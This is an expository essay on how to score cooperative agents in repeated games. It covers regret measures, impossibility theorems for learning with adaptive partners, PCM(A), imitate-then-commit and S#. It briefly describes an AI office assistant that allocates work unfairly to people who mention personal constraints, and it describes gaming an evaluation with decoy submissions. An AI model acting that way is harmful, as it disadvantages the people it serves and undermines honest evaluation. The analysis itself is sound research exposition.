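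Finally, a guarantee can be useful to people who disagree about probabilities. Savage imagines that Peter and Paul must place a joint bet on which way a large electorate voted. Peter is sure that 55% voted in favour, and Paul is sure that 55% voted against. If they agree to follow the majority in a random sample of 1,001 ballots, each sees only about a 0.0008 chance of losing the bet, and neither has to give up his opinion. Savage generalises this into a rule that a group should choose the action that minimises the largest of its members' expected losses, with each member's loss calculated from that member's own probabilities. Two carmakers and a road authority might accept a convoy protocol chosen by this rule.

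Savage himself criticized the rule. It gives an opinion the same influence whether one person or a thousand hold it, and members may misreport their opinions to sway the result. Once the sample is counted, either Peter or Paul will probably wish he could break the contract. A published guarantee also covers only the stated class of partners, and a buyer can't easily check whether the next partner belongs to it. Even for partners in that class, the guarantee may be too low to be of much use. Later work on ad hoc teamwork shows that an agent trained for maximin can end up mostly defecting.

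### Regret depends on which options exist

Minimax regret escapes the ladder problem, but its failure with new options is awkward for a score. Let policies f and g have these results in two situations:

| | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Largest regret without h | Largest regret with h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **f** | 8 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| **g** | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| **h** | 0 | 9 | – | 8 |

When only f and g are available, the best results in situations 1 and 2 are 8 and 5, and f ranks first with a largest regret of 3. Adding h raises the best result in situation 2 to 9. This increases f's largest regret to 7, so g now ranks first. Adding h therefore reverses the order of f and g, even though nobody would choose h.

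Adding h can also reverse the ranking under the ratio rule. With these numbers, g ranks above f with or without h. But if f scored 3 instead of 2 in situation 2, adding h would lower f's lowest ratio from 0.6 to 0.33, while g's would stay at 0.5, so g would move above f.

Anderson and Zachary warn that firms competing for a contract could game a process that uses minimax regret. They prove that any option that is the sole best in at least one scenario can win if somebody adds a suitable decoy. The decoy does extremely well in that scenario and badly in all the others. It raises every existing option's regret in that scenario by the same amount, enough to make that scenario decide the comparison. The favoured option then wins because it had no regret there before.

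Comparing agents in pairs doesn't solve the problem, because the results can form a cycle. Suppose three agents get (0, 1, 2), (2, 0, 1) and (1, 2, 0) in three situations. In pairwise comparisons, the second beats the first, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third. Each time, the winner's largest regret is 1 and the loser's is 2.

If the benchmark is the best result among the agents that developers have submitted, a developer can improve its agent's rank by also submitting a decoy. Submissions cannot change a benchmark defined as the best welfare that any permitted strategy could reach in each situation, but the evaluator has to say which strategies are permitted, for example how much computation they may use and whether they may send messages. In a complicated game, the evaluator may also have only an estimate of this optimum, and a better estimate could change the ranking.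 That seems acceptable, because learning that 9 was possible in situation 2 is information about how badly f did there.

### Between the worst case and the average

An evaluator who can't justify one prior may still be able to rule some out. The score can then be the lowest average welfare under any prior in a set Π:

$$\min_{p\in\Pi}\;\sum_i p_i\,W_i(\pi)$$

Here *p* assigns a probability to each situation *i*, and *W* is the welfare that policy π achieves in that situation. The rule is the ordinary average if Π contains a single prior, and maximin if it contains every prior. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) credits Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler with an axiomatic basis for the rule. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) points out that adding new options cannot change how the rule ranks the old ones.

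Anderson and Zachary suggest building such a set by requiring an extreme scenario to be no more likely than the ordinary scenario it is based on. In the table with P and Q, suppose C is an extreme version of A. The worst permitted prior then gives A and C a probability of 1/2 each, so P scores 3.5 and Q scores 4.95. If the hopeless situation D must also be no more likely than A, the worst prior gives A, C and D a third each. The scores fall to 2.33 for P and 3.3 for Q, so Q still scores higher. The evaluator has to defend a claim about relative likelihood, which is easier than defending exact probabilities.

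Another compromise is to average over the worst few per cent of cases. Suppose one agent scores 0 in one of 100 equally likely tests and 0.9 in the rest, while a second scores 0.1 in all of them. The second has the higher minimum, but over the worst five tests the first averages 0.72 and the second 0.1, which fits most people's idea of which agent cooperates better. This method still needs a prior, because "the worst five per cent" is undefined until someone decides how much each case counts. It also understates the danger from partners who can seek out the one test that the first agent fails.

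An evaluator can instead set a floor and choose the agent with the highest average among those that never fall below it. A floor on raw welfare has the same faults as maximin. A floor of 0.9 admits Q, but a floor of 0.91 excludes it, which gives up 3 in both A and B to gain 0.1 in C. With D included, no agent passes any floor above 0. A floor on the ratio works better if the evaluator leaves out situations where there is almost nothing to gain. With a ratio floor of 0.8, Q passes with 0.9 and P fails with 0.6. If partners later learn to exploit the agent, the average may no longer describe the cases it meets, but the floor still holds as long as those partners belong to the stated class.

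## Why no agent can guarantee cooperation with every possible partner

Suppose the second friend in Bach or Stravinsky can also stay at home, in which case neither friend gets anything. If the class of partners includes someone who always stays at home, every agent has a worst-case score of 0 relative to the best welfare in the game.

Comparing the agent's result with the best result anyone could achieve with the same partner avoids this problem. But if the class of partners is wide enough, no agent can be guaranteed to match that benchmark with every partner.

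### Counting the partner's reactions

Loftin and Oliehoek measure an agent's shortfall by its adaptive regret:

$$R(\pi,\rho)=\max_{e\in E}V(e,\rho)-V(\pi,\rho)$$

Here π is the agent, ρ is the partner, and V is the agent's long-run average payoff per round. E is a list of simple strategies, such as always going to Bach. Adaptive regret is how much more the agent would have earned by following the best strategy on the list from the first round, given how the partner would have reacted to it. External regret is the same comparison, but with the partner's moves kept as they were.

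*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) shows how much external regret and adaptive regret can differ. In its Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other player gets 0. Two players who follow tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other's last move, always cooperate and earn 0.6 per round. Each has an external regret of 0.4 per round, because defecting against a partner who kept cooperating would have earned 1. But a tit-for-tat partner would have retaliated, and constant defection would have earned 0.2 per round in the long run, so the adaptive regret is zero. If both players instead learn to eliminate their external regret, they end up defecting.

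Policy regret is the same comparison as adaptive regret, made over a finite number of rounds. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) defined it in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* because an algorithm can achieve low external regret by making the alternatives look bad. If an action provokes a response that makes every action equally useless, an agent that keeps repeating that action has almost no external regret.

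### One wrong first move

Loftin and Oliehoek illustrate the difficulty with a small repeated game. If both players receive the payoff shown, the game could describe two cars that can each use protocol A or protocol B, where the partner's car can also keep a safe distance.

| | Partner: A | Partner: B | Partner: safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent: A** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Agent: B** | 0 | 2 | 1 |

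One possible partner uses A as long as the agent does, but keeps a safe distance forever once the agent has used B. Another does the same with A and B swapped. Game theorists call such strategies grim triggers. An agent that knew which of the two partners it faced could earn 2 in every round.

An agent that doesn't know which of the two partners it has must open with protocol A or protocol B, and either choice makes one of the partners withdraw permanently. If it always opens with A, it earns 2 per round with one partner and 1 with the other. The most it can guarantee with both is an expected 1.5 per round, by tossing a coin before the first round and keeping to the result. Its adaptive regret is then 0.5 with either partner, because the right opening would have earned 2. Its average external regret is zero even after a wrong opening, because both protocols earn 1 once the partner has withdrawn.

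Arora, Dekel and Tewari use the same trick against any learning algorithm. They pick an opening move that the algorithm makes with positive probability *p*, and construct an opponent who imposes a loss of 1 in every later round if the algorithm opens with that move, whatever it does afterwards, and no loss otherwise. The algorithm's expected loss is about *p* per round, and playing any other action in every round would have avoided this loss.

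Loftin and Oliehoek concede that grim triggers may seem unrealistic between cooperators, but think a partner could plausibly retreat to a safe option when the other player does something unexpected. For example, a car that receives an unfamiliar signal might keep its distance for the rest of the trip.

### Partners who forgive

An evaluator could exclude partners who hold a grudge. The strictest way to do this is to require the partner to be flexible, which means that each strategy on the list has a fixed value that the agent can estimate by trying the strategy for a while, whatever happened before. After a trial of *s* rounds, the expected error of the estimate must be at most *c*/*s*ʳ, where *r* is more than 1/4 and neither *c* nor *r* depends on the history. Some learning algorithms have no adaptive regret with such partners.

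However, flexibility excludes some ordinary learners. In fictitious play, a player counts how often the other has used each action and chooses the best response to those frequencies. Suppose the agent in the table uses A for 1,000 rounds and then switches to B. A partner using fictitious play keeps using A until the agent has used B about 1,000 times. In a trial of 500 rounds, B would appear to be worth 0, although it is worth 2 in the long run. After a million rounds of A, the agent would have to persist with B for about a million rounds, so no trial length is always enough.

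Loftin and Oliehoek therefore define a weaker condition, calling a partner open-ended if each strategy on the list has the same long-run value after every possible history, however long the partner takes to adapt. Grim triggers fail this condition. Fictitious play satisfies it in every game where the players share the same payoff, if the list contains only constant actions, because the agent's old moves eventually become a negligible share of all its moves.

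### The impossibility theorem

Open-ended partners forgive every mistake, but Loftin and Oliehoek prove that no agent can do as well as possible with all of them. Their game has *N* actions for each player, which we can think of as radio channels. Both players get 1 if they choose the same channel and 0 otherwise, and the list E contains the *N* strategies of always staying on one channel. For any learning algorithm and any *N* of at least 3, there is an open-ended partner with whom the agent's adaptive regret is at least

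$$\frac12\left[\frac{N-2}{N}-\delta\right]^2$$

where δ can be any positive number below (*N* − 2)/*N*. As δ approaches 0, the bound approaches 0.056 for three channels and 0.32 for ten. With very many channels it approaches 1/2, or half of the highest possible payoff. The version in the conference proceedings states the theorem for every *N* from 1 upwards, which cannot be right, since an agent with only one action has nothing to regret. A corrected version requires at least three.

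For each agent, the proof constructs a partner whose design can depend on the agent's algorithm but not on the outcomes of any random choices the agent will make.

Suppose there are ten channels and the agent always settles on one eventually. The partner first chooses channels at random until the agent has almost certainly settled. There must be at least one channel, say channel 7, that the agent settles on with probability at most 1/10. After the random phase, the partner chooses channel 7 whenever the agent used it in the previous round, and otherwise keeps choosing at random. An agent that has settled on another channel sees only random choices, so it never learns that using channel 7 would lead the partner to choose it too. The agent's overall expected payoff is at most about 0.2, with 0.1 from the chance that it settled on channel 7 and about 0.1 from random matches on other channels.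 Always using channel 7 would have earned 1 in the long run, so the regret is at least 0.8.

An agent that never stops exploring will try channel 7 again, but a different partner can defeat it. Each time the agent changes channel, the partner's designer can calculate how long it is likely to stay. The partner chooses channels at random for that long and only then joins the agent, which has almost always left by then. By lengthening the waits, the designer can make each prediction half as likely to be wrong as the one before, which keeps the total chance of ever being wrong as small as desired. The agent earns about 0.1 per round, although staying on any channel would have earned it 1.

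The agent could also leave settling to chance, exploring forever with probability γ when its partner plays at random. With ten channels and a negligible δ, the trap for agents that settle causes a regret of at least 0.8 − γ, and the trap for explorers causes at least 0.8γ. The designer picks the trap with the larger bound. The agent's best choice is therefore γ = 4/9, which makes both bounds about 0.36. Loftin and Oliehoek simplify this result to the formula above, which gives a slightly lower bound of 0.32.

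For agents of this mixed kind, the proof may require a partner that no computer could run. The partner has to simulate the agent to predict when it will change channel, and if the agent might never change again, the simulation might never end. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a computable agent could have no adaptive regret with every computable open-ended partner.

### When both players are learning sincerely

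Learning can also fail with partners that look less contrived than these, even when both players are trying to do well. The economist John Nachbar studied players who each start with a belief about the other's strategy, update it by Bayes' rule after every round, and always play a best response to it.

No belief lets a player predict every possible opponent. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) gives a short proof for an opponent with two actions, Left and Right. After any history, a forecasting rule assigns some probability to Left. An opponent can play Left whenever that probability is 1/2 or less, and Right otherwise, which makes the forecast wrong by at least 1/2 in every round. A player who wants to make accurate predictions must therefore rule out some of the opponent's possible strategies.

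Suppose two players each get 1 when they choose the same action, H or T, and −1 when they don't. Each believes that the other always plays H, always plays T, or tosses a coin every round, and gives each possibility some probability. One best response is to open with a guess and then always play the other player's opening action. If one opens with H and the other with T, they swap actions in the second round and mismatch forever. After the second round, each has seen the other play both actions and concludes that the other is tossing a coin. Every action does equally well against a coin-tosser, so neither has a reason to change.

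Both players are rational given their beliefs and want to coordinate, but they fail because each uses a strategy that the other had ruled out. Adding these strategies to their beliefs would not solve the problem in general, because the best response to the enlarged set of strategies may again lie outside it.

Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, makes this precise with three conditions on the strategies that the players consider possible:

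- Each player can learn to predict any of the other's strategies in the set.
- Each player has a best response, or something arbitrarily close to one, that the other considers possible.
- The set is varied enough not to build in an agreement beforehand. If it contains a strategy, for example, it should also contain simple variants with the actions relabelled.

In a large class of repeated games, no beliefs satisfy all three. The class includes Bach or Stravinsky and many coordination games.

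The proof gives each strategy an "evil twin", an opposing strategy that would make the original a poor choice for anyone who had learned to predict the twin. In some games, players do well only by choosing different actions, as when two cars meet at opposite ends of a single-lane bridge. If a car's software makes no random choices, its evil twin is an exact copy of itself, because the two cars always go together or wait together. A varied set of strategies contains the twin, and a player who can learn to predict every strategy in the set would eventually notice that its own strategy was failing against the twin, so that strategy cannot have been a best response.

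The theorem does not apply to the Prisoner's Dilemma when the players care little about the future, because defecting is then a best response to any belief. This exception does not help achieve cooperation. Nachbar's result is also weaker than Loftin and Oliehoek's in one respect, because it shows only that successful learning depends on the players' beliefs already being somewhat compatible, not that learning must fail.

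### Forgiving mistakes and assuming rationality

Excusing the agent's early mistakes removes the regret in the grim-trigger example but doesn't affect the main theorem. Loftin and Oliehoek consider a version of regret whose benchmark is what the best listed strategy could earn after the worst possible history. With a grim partner, that history is one in which the agent has already triggered the partner's punishment, so the benchmark falls from 2 to 1 and the agent has no regret. With an open-ended partner, each strategy's long-run value is the same after every history, so neither the benchmark nor the bound changes.

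Considering only rational partners looks more promising. The partner in the radio game gets the same payoff as the agent, so it too earns only 0.1 per round while it chooses at random. It could earn nearly 1 by following an agent that has settled on one choice.

Loftin and Oliehoek suggest two ways to make the restriction precise. The evaluator could require the partner to use the simplest strategy that is a best response to its beliefs about the agent. A partner who is sure that the agent will always use protocol A would then use A, since a grim trigger is more complicated and earns no more. Alternatively, the evaluator could limit how many levels of reasoning a partner uses. Players at the lowest level ignore what the other player does, those at the next level respond to such players, and so on. They do not provide an algorithm with a guarantee for either restriction.

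Requiring partners to be rational would not be enough, because the two players who mismatch forever in Nachbar's example are rational too. The evaluator also needs to restrict what partners believe. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, shows what a suitable restriction can achieve. He observes that the evil twin also harms himself in a coordination game, so players who expect each other to optimise do not need to be able to predict him. They only need to be able to learn to predict the play that their own best responses produce.

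Norman considers coordination games in which each player knows that the other's strategy depends on at most a certain number of recent rounds, and initially treats all such strategies as equally likely. If that number is large enough, some nearly optimal strategies eventually lead the players to match. His proof uses a rule that repeats an action after a match and randomises after a mismatch, much like the agent that scored about 0.8 in ten rounds of Bach or Stravinsky. But the result depends on both players holding these beliefs, and an agent cannot control what its partner believes. For games like matching pennies, where one player wins whatever the other loses, a version of Nachbar's impossibility result still holds, at least for impatient players.

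Low regret with a rational partner does not ensure high welfare either. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that when both players use certain common learning algorithms that change their behaviour gradually, low external regret also brings low policy regret. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, two such learners can therefore end up both defecting and getting 0.2 each, with almost no regret by either measure. Given how the other learns, neither could have done much better by always playing the same action, but both would have got three times as much by cooperating.

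### How much of the candidate definition survives

If the class of partners contains every open-ended strategy, the worst-case score is close to useless as a measure of competence, because it can rank a good learning algorithm no higher than random choice. An agent that picks one of ten channels at random in every round matches any partner 10% of the time, so it scores at least 0.1. Loftin and Oliehoek's proof implies that an agent that never stops exploring cannot guarantee more than that. An agent that always settles can guarantee at most 0.2, and no agent can guarantee more than about 0.64.

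The theorem is less of a problem if the evaluator fixes a narrower class of partners in advance, because it proves that every agent does badly with some partner, not that some partner defeats every agent. For instance, an agent that stays on any one channel cooperates easily with the partner who outwaits explorers. A guarantee can also be informative without being perfect. With the two grim partners, an agent that always opens with A has a worst-case score of 1/2 relative to the best possible with each partner, and an agent that tosses a coin scores 3/4. The definition sensibly ranks the coin-tossing agent higher, even though neither agent can reach 1.

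Any class of partners that allows near-zero regret must limit how those partners use their memory. Liu and colleagues prove that without such a limit, regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Their condition requires the influence of past events to fade exponentially over later rounds. This excludes grim triggers but also fictitious play, which gives the first round as much weight as the latest.

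Even a short memory is not enough if the game is complicated. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) studies games where the situation changes as the players act, and partners who respond only to the agent's current plan, always in the same way. The agent may still have to try a substantial share of all possible plans to find one that works. If a trip involves five decisions, each with ten possible traffic situations and two actions, there are 2⁵⁰ plans, or about a million billion. Nguyen-Tang and Arora obtain much better guarantees by also requiring the partner to respond similarly to similar plans, so the agent learns something from each trip about plans it has not tried.

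## Guarantees for partners who meet stated conditions

An agent cannot cooperate well with every possible partner, but it can offer a strong guarantee for some partners and a weaker one for the rest. Powers, Shoham and Vu (2006), in *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems*, make three demands on a learning algorithm in a repeated two-player game:

- Targeted optimality: with any partner in a chosen target class, the agent's average payoff is close to what a best response would earn.
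- Auto-compatibility: when the algorithm plays a copy of itself, the average payoffs are Pareto-optimal, so neither copy could gain without the other losing.
- Safety: with any other partner, the agent's average payoff is at least close to its security payoff, the most it can secure whatever the partner does.

The security payoff can be low. In Bach or Stravinsky, the first friend can secure only 2/3 on average, by going to Bach one time in three. In the following Prisoner's Dilemma, from Powers and Shoham's *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, the security payoff is 1, the payoff from mutual defection.

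| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Agent defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Requiring low external regret with every partner would ensure safety, but Powers and Shoham object in *Learning against opponents with bounded memory* that an agent without external regret cannot keep cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Auto-compatibility, by contrast, requires two copies of an agent to reach mutual cooperation, because each gets 3 from mutual cooperation and only 1 from mutual defection.

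Safety has a drawback in the game of Chicken, where no algorithm that satisfies it can be a best response to itself. Each player can dare or yield. If only one dares, that player gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both yield, each gets 2, and if both dare, each gets 0. The security payoff is 1, so a partner who knows that the agent will insist on at least 1 can dare in every round and collect 4.

### How the algorithm sorts its partners

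Powers and colleagues meet the three demands with an algorithm called PCM(A), short for "partition, coordinate and monitor". Its target class consists of partners whose behaviour depends only on the last *k* rounds, such as tit-for-tat with *k* = 1. With a single partner, it works roughly as follows:

1. The agent plays one action for a fixed number of rounds and then another for just as long. A copy does the same, so the two can recognise each other.
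2. The agent counts what the partner does after each possible history of *k* rounds. If these frequencies stay stable, it assumes that the partner belongs to the target class and computes a best response from the counts.
3. If the partner seems to be a copy, both look for a sequence of joint actions that maximises their total payoff while giving each at least its security payoff. If they start on different sequences, they switch at random until they agree.
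4. If this fails, or if payoffs later fall short of the plan, the agent plays the strategy that secures its security payoff.

A variant of PCM(A) starts with a teaching phase. The agent picks an outcome that suits it and also gives the partner more than its security payoff. The agent then plays its own part in that outcome, and if the partner deviates, punishes it until it plays its part again. In simulations, this variant earned more than PCM(A) when paired with learning partners outside the target class.

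The algorithm must know both players' payoffs, observe every action, and have the right value of *k*. If each player has two actions, there are 4 possible histories of one round, 1,024 of five rounds and more than a million of ten. Powers and colleagues say that a learning period exponential in *k* is unavoidable, because there may be only one of these histories after which a partner responds well.

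An agent can take a long time to learn how a partner behaves, even when the partner's memory is short. Suppose a partner who has been defecting returns to cooperation with probability 1/1,000 in any round after the agent has cooperated. The agent must cooperate for about a thousand rounds to tell this partner from one who always defects. Grim triggers are worse, because after a single defection they never cooperate again, however long the agent does. Powers and colleagues therefore compare the agent only with what it could still achieve after the learning period.

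In tests on a large collection of games with payoffs between −1 and 1, two copies of a simpler version, designed for partners who do not adapt, earned 0.496 on average. The best rival learning algorithm earned 0.400 with a copy of itself, and two players who secured only their security payoffs earned 0.103. These games lasted 200,000 rounds. In four-player games, shortening the interaction to 5,000 rounds lowered the average only from 0.272 to 0.259, but even 5,000 rounds may be too many for brief encounters, such as two cars meeting on a motorway.

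The three demands also concern the agent's own payoff, which can conflict with welfare. The best response to a partner who always cooperates is to defect, which gives a total payoff of 4 when 6 was possible. Since the algorithm has access to everyone's payoffs, a designer could make it maximise their sum instead. It would then approach the highest welfare achievable with any given partner in the target class, which is the kind of guarantee the candidate definition requires. But the agent would have to give up safety. With a partner who always defects, the sum is highest if the agent cooperates (0 + 4 instead of 1 + 1), and the agent then gets less than its security payoff in every round.

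### Populations whose members already cooperate

A fixed memory limit is a poor description of people, who may remember a slight for years. Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek (2023), in *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems*, instead describe partners by what they achieve, alone and with each other. Bandyopadhyay, Çelikok and Loftin (2025), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate in Populations*, develop the idea with the example of two surgeons who have never worked together but can operate as a team because they had similar training. Each can work in one of three ways:

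| | Inexperienced: fast | Inexperienced: balanced | Inexperienced: cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experienced: fast** | 4, 2 | 5, 4 | 3, 3 |
| **Experienced: balanced** | 5, 4 | 6, 6 | 4, 5 |
| **Experienced: cautious** | 3, 3 | 4, 5 | 7, 7 |

The surgeons are in a Nash equilibrium if both are balanced or both are cautious, but they do better if both are cautious. A Nash equilibrium is Pareto-optimal if no other Nash equilibrium makes one player better off without making the other worse off, so only the cautious equilibrium is Pareto-optimal here.

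In the model, a population is socially intelligent if, over interactions of *T* rounds, all its members are consistent and every two of them are compatible. An agent is consistent if its average external regret is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, whoever its partner is. Two agents are compatible if, with probability at least 1 − δ, there is a Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium in which neither would have earned more than ε per round above what it actually earned.

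Neither condition requires cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, so it counts as Pareto-optimal among equilibria even though both players prefer mutual cooperation. Consistency rules out lasting cooperation, because two players who always cooperate each have an external regret of 1 per round. A population of permanent defectors is therefore socially intelligent with a welfare of 2 out of a possible 6, although it would fail auto-compatibility.

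The agent in this model is an outsider who wants to cooperate with members of the population but doesn't know their preferences. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues judge it by altruistic regret, which measures the partner's shortfall:

$$R^{\text{alt}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(v^{*}-v_t\right)$$

Here *v*ₜ is the partner's payoff in round *t*, and *v*\* is the partner's payoff in its worst Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium. In Bach or Stravinsky, the friend who prefers Stravinsky gets 1 if both go to Bach, so *v*\* is 1. An agent that always meets this friend at Bach has no altruistic regret, and every missed meeting adds 1 to the regret.

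Altruistic regret ignores the agent's own payoff. If the agent always cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a consistent partner learns to defect and gets 4, while *v*\* is 1. Altruistic regret is then −3 per round, which counts as excellent even though the agent gets nothing. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues expect that in practical tasks, what is good for the partner will usually be good for the agent too. That seems reasonable for surgery, but a class of games that includes the Prisoner's Dilemma needs a measure that counts both players' payoffs.

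### Secret handshakes

An agent that knows only that a population is socially intelligent cannot be sure of cooperating with its members at a first meeting, because they may recognise each other by an arbitrary handshake. For example, they might open with a certain sequence of actions, cooperate with anyone who gives the right reply, and otherwise switch to an ordinary algorithm that keeps external regret low. They remain consistent because the handshake takes only a few rounds and the fallback algorithm is itself consistent. Loftin and colleagues point out that any socially intelligent population could adopt such a handshake. An agent able to cooperate with all of these populations would therefore have to cooperate with every consistent partner, including those that have already switched to the fallback algorithm.

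Consistent partners may give no hint of what they want. Suppose an agent and its partner bring each other tea or coffee every morning, and each one's payoff depends only on the drink it receives. The partner gets 4 from its favourite and 2 from the other. The drink it brings doesn't affect its own payoff, so it never has any external regret and has no reason to choose in a way that reveals its taste. An agent that can't see the partner's payoffs can only guess, and each wrong guess lowers the partner's payoff by 2. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues use a game with this structure to prove that for some consistent populations, no amount of observation is enough to solve this problem.

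*Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin, 2025) describes how something similar could happen in an office. A software team uses an AI assistant that often allocates work unfairly to people who have mentioned personal constraints, so the team members stop mentioning them. The assistant never learned to ask about constraints because it learned from conversations between people, in which colleagues do talk about them.

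### Imitate, then commit

The outsider may be able to learn the handshake from records of *K* interactions between members of the population, including their actions and preferences. It could try to imitate a member for the whole interaction, but there may be far too many possible histories for the records to cover.

The difficulty is greatest if the members are compatible but not consistent, because they may then punish a single mistake until the end. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues prove that for some populations of this kind, any method of learning from the records has an expected altruistic regret of at least

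$$\frac{T-k}{e}\cdot\frac{N-2}{N-1}\cdot\min\left\{\frac12,\;\frac{(N-1)^{k-1}-1}{2K+1}\right\}$$

where *N* is the number of actions, *k* is the length of the handshake in rounds, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. In the proof, each player's opening moves form a challenge, and the other player must answer with the one correct action. Records show the right answer only to challenges that have already come up. With four actions and a handshake of 11 rounds, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible challenges. An outsider with 1,000 records loses the partner at least 0.12 per round after the handshake. Reducing this bound to a tenth of that would take about 590,000 records.

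If the members are also consistent, the outsider does not have to imitate them for so long. The strategy that Bandyopadhyay and colleagues call imitate-then-commit has five steps:

1. Collect the records.
2. Imitate a member for the first *m* rounds. After any history that appears in the records, choose each action as often as the members did, and after any other history, choose at random.
3. Count how often each pair of actions occurred in these rounds.
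4. Draw one of the partner's actions at random, in proportion to how often the partner used it, and look up what the agent itself did in the rounds when the partner used that action.
5. Behave that way for the rest of the interaction, whatever the partner does.

Suppose the population's convention in Bach or Stravinsky is to take turns, and the partner prefers Stravinsky. After the imitation phase, the pair has gone to each concert half the time. The agent then picks one of the two concerts at random and goes there in every later round. A consistent partner learns to go there too, because going elsewhere earns nothing. The partner has an equal chance of earning 1 or 2 per round, so its expected payoff is 1.5, the same as its average from taking turns. If the agent instead picked at random again every round, it would still visit each concert equally often, but the partner could earn at most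 1 per round on average.

Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations*, prove that this way of committing does not lower the partner's expected payoff in any game if the partner plays a best response to the agent's new behaviour. They describe the second phase as an attempt to "coerce" the partner. The word seems apt because, in the example, the partner has an even chance of going to Bach every time, even though its own population would have taken turns.

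The guarantee in the 2025 paper is that average altruistic regret per round is at most the population's own error allowances (the various ε and δ) plus

$$\min\left\{1,\;\frac{N^{2(m+1)}\,m\,\log K}{K}\right\}$$

This term limits how far the imitation can differ from what it imitates. It grows exponentially with the number of imitated rounds *m*, but not with the length *T* of the whole interaction. With two actions, reducing it to 0.1 takes about 3 million records for five imitated rounds and about 10 billion for ten. By the same formula, imitating a whole interaction of 100 rounds would take about 10⁶⁶ records.

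The remaining requirement is far smaller than that of plain imitation, but still too large to meet in most settings. The designer also can't make the imitation phase as short as they like, because the members must already be compatible within it. If each player loses a full round's payoff to a handshake, it takes ten rounds to bring the average loss down to 0.1.

A better method might need fewer records, but the number would still grow exponentially with *k*, the length of the handshake. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues prove a lower bound of roughly *N*ᵏ⁻² records for socially intelligent populations. Consistency limits the length of a handshake, because members may waste only about ε*T* rounds on it. If *T* is 1,000 and ε is 0.01, that is about ten rounds. A population with stricter standards of rationality is therefore easier for an outsider to join.

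These figures assume that histories are unrelated to one another. A learner that recognises similar situations could presumably manage with far fewer records, as language models do when they continue a conversation they have never seen. Çelikok and colleagues conclude more generally from the result that imitating people throughout a long collaboration may be the wrong objective for training an assistant.

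In *Towards Deployment of Robust Cooperative AI Agents*, Ghosh, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2020) assume that partners with similar hidden characteristics have similar preferences and behave in similar ways. The agent prepares a best response for each of a range of characteristics, estimates the partner's from its actions, and uses the nearest prepared response. The guaranteed limit on the agent's loss grows with the error in the estimate and with how much the partner's actions affect what happens next, on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, if the highest possible total reward is 10, later rewards count for 10% less each round, the estimate is off by 0.01, and the constants describing similarity are both 1, then the agent loses at most about 0.8 when the partner's influence is 0.05. When the influence is 1, the limit is about 14, which is more than the highest possible reward, so it guarantees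 nothing.

### S#: an older experiment with machines and people

Crandall et al. ran experiments comparing 25 algorithms in all 144 types of two-player, two-action games, over 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. They ranked the algorithms on six measures, including the average payoff over all games and partners, the worst relative result, and success in elimination tournaments.

The winner, S++, chooses among a set of ready-made strategies. It first computes up to five compromises between the players' interests, some fair and some favouring one side. For each compromise, it has one strategy that follows it and another that also punishes a partner who deviates. It can also play for its security payoff or use a simple learning algorithm. S++ keeps an estimate of the average payoff it can achieve, chooses only among strategies that might reach it, and adjusts the estimate based on the payoffs it receives.

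S++ came first or second on every measure at every length, and always first on the worst relative result. Powers and Shoham's Manipulator, a predecessor of PCM(A), came second overall. Three algorithms designed to minimise external regret had average ranks between 17 and 19. These poor ranks suggest that sensible designers may not build consistent agents, but they do not refute the theory of socially intelligent populations, which requires the partners to be consistent rather than the agent.

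S++ did much worse with people. In four repeated games of at least 50 rounds, S++ and its human partner cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds. Crandall et al. counted a round as cooperative if the players chose the outcome with the highest Nash welfare, measured from their security payoffs. People did not cooperate consistently with each other either.

The researchers then let the players send messages from a fixed list before each round. The extended algorithm, S#, can propose a plan, threaten to punish a deviation, and forgive. It also takes its partner's proposals into account, but gives them less weight if the partner doesn't keep to them. Three studies of S# involved 220 participants and 472 repeated games. In the last study, 66 people played Chicken, the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game that rewards taking turns, without being told whether their partner was a person. Messages doubled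 the rate of cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#.

Two copies of S# cooperated more often than either other kind of pair. Without messages, they cooperated about as often as people did with messages. Crandall et al. attribute much of the difference to loyalty and honesty. S# rarely abandoned cooperation once it was established and usually did what it had announced, whereas many people deviated or broke promises. Crandall et al. estimate that pairs of people would have done nearly as well as two copies of S# if they had been as loyal and honest.

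In the experiments, people played only five different games with versions of S#, always in pairs and with full information about the payoffs and each other's moves. The later article *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* notes that S# often fails to establish cooperation with people when it cannot talk to them. The worst relative result is only the worst among 25 known algorithms, and the ranking uses the agent's own payoff. S++ learned to bully some of the weaker algorithms, which raised its score but not necessarily welfare.

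### Checking whether a partner qualifies

A guarantee for partners who meet a condition is most useful if someone can check whether a given partner meets it. Safety holds with every partner, so no such check is required.

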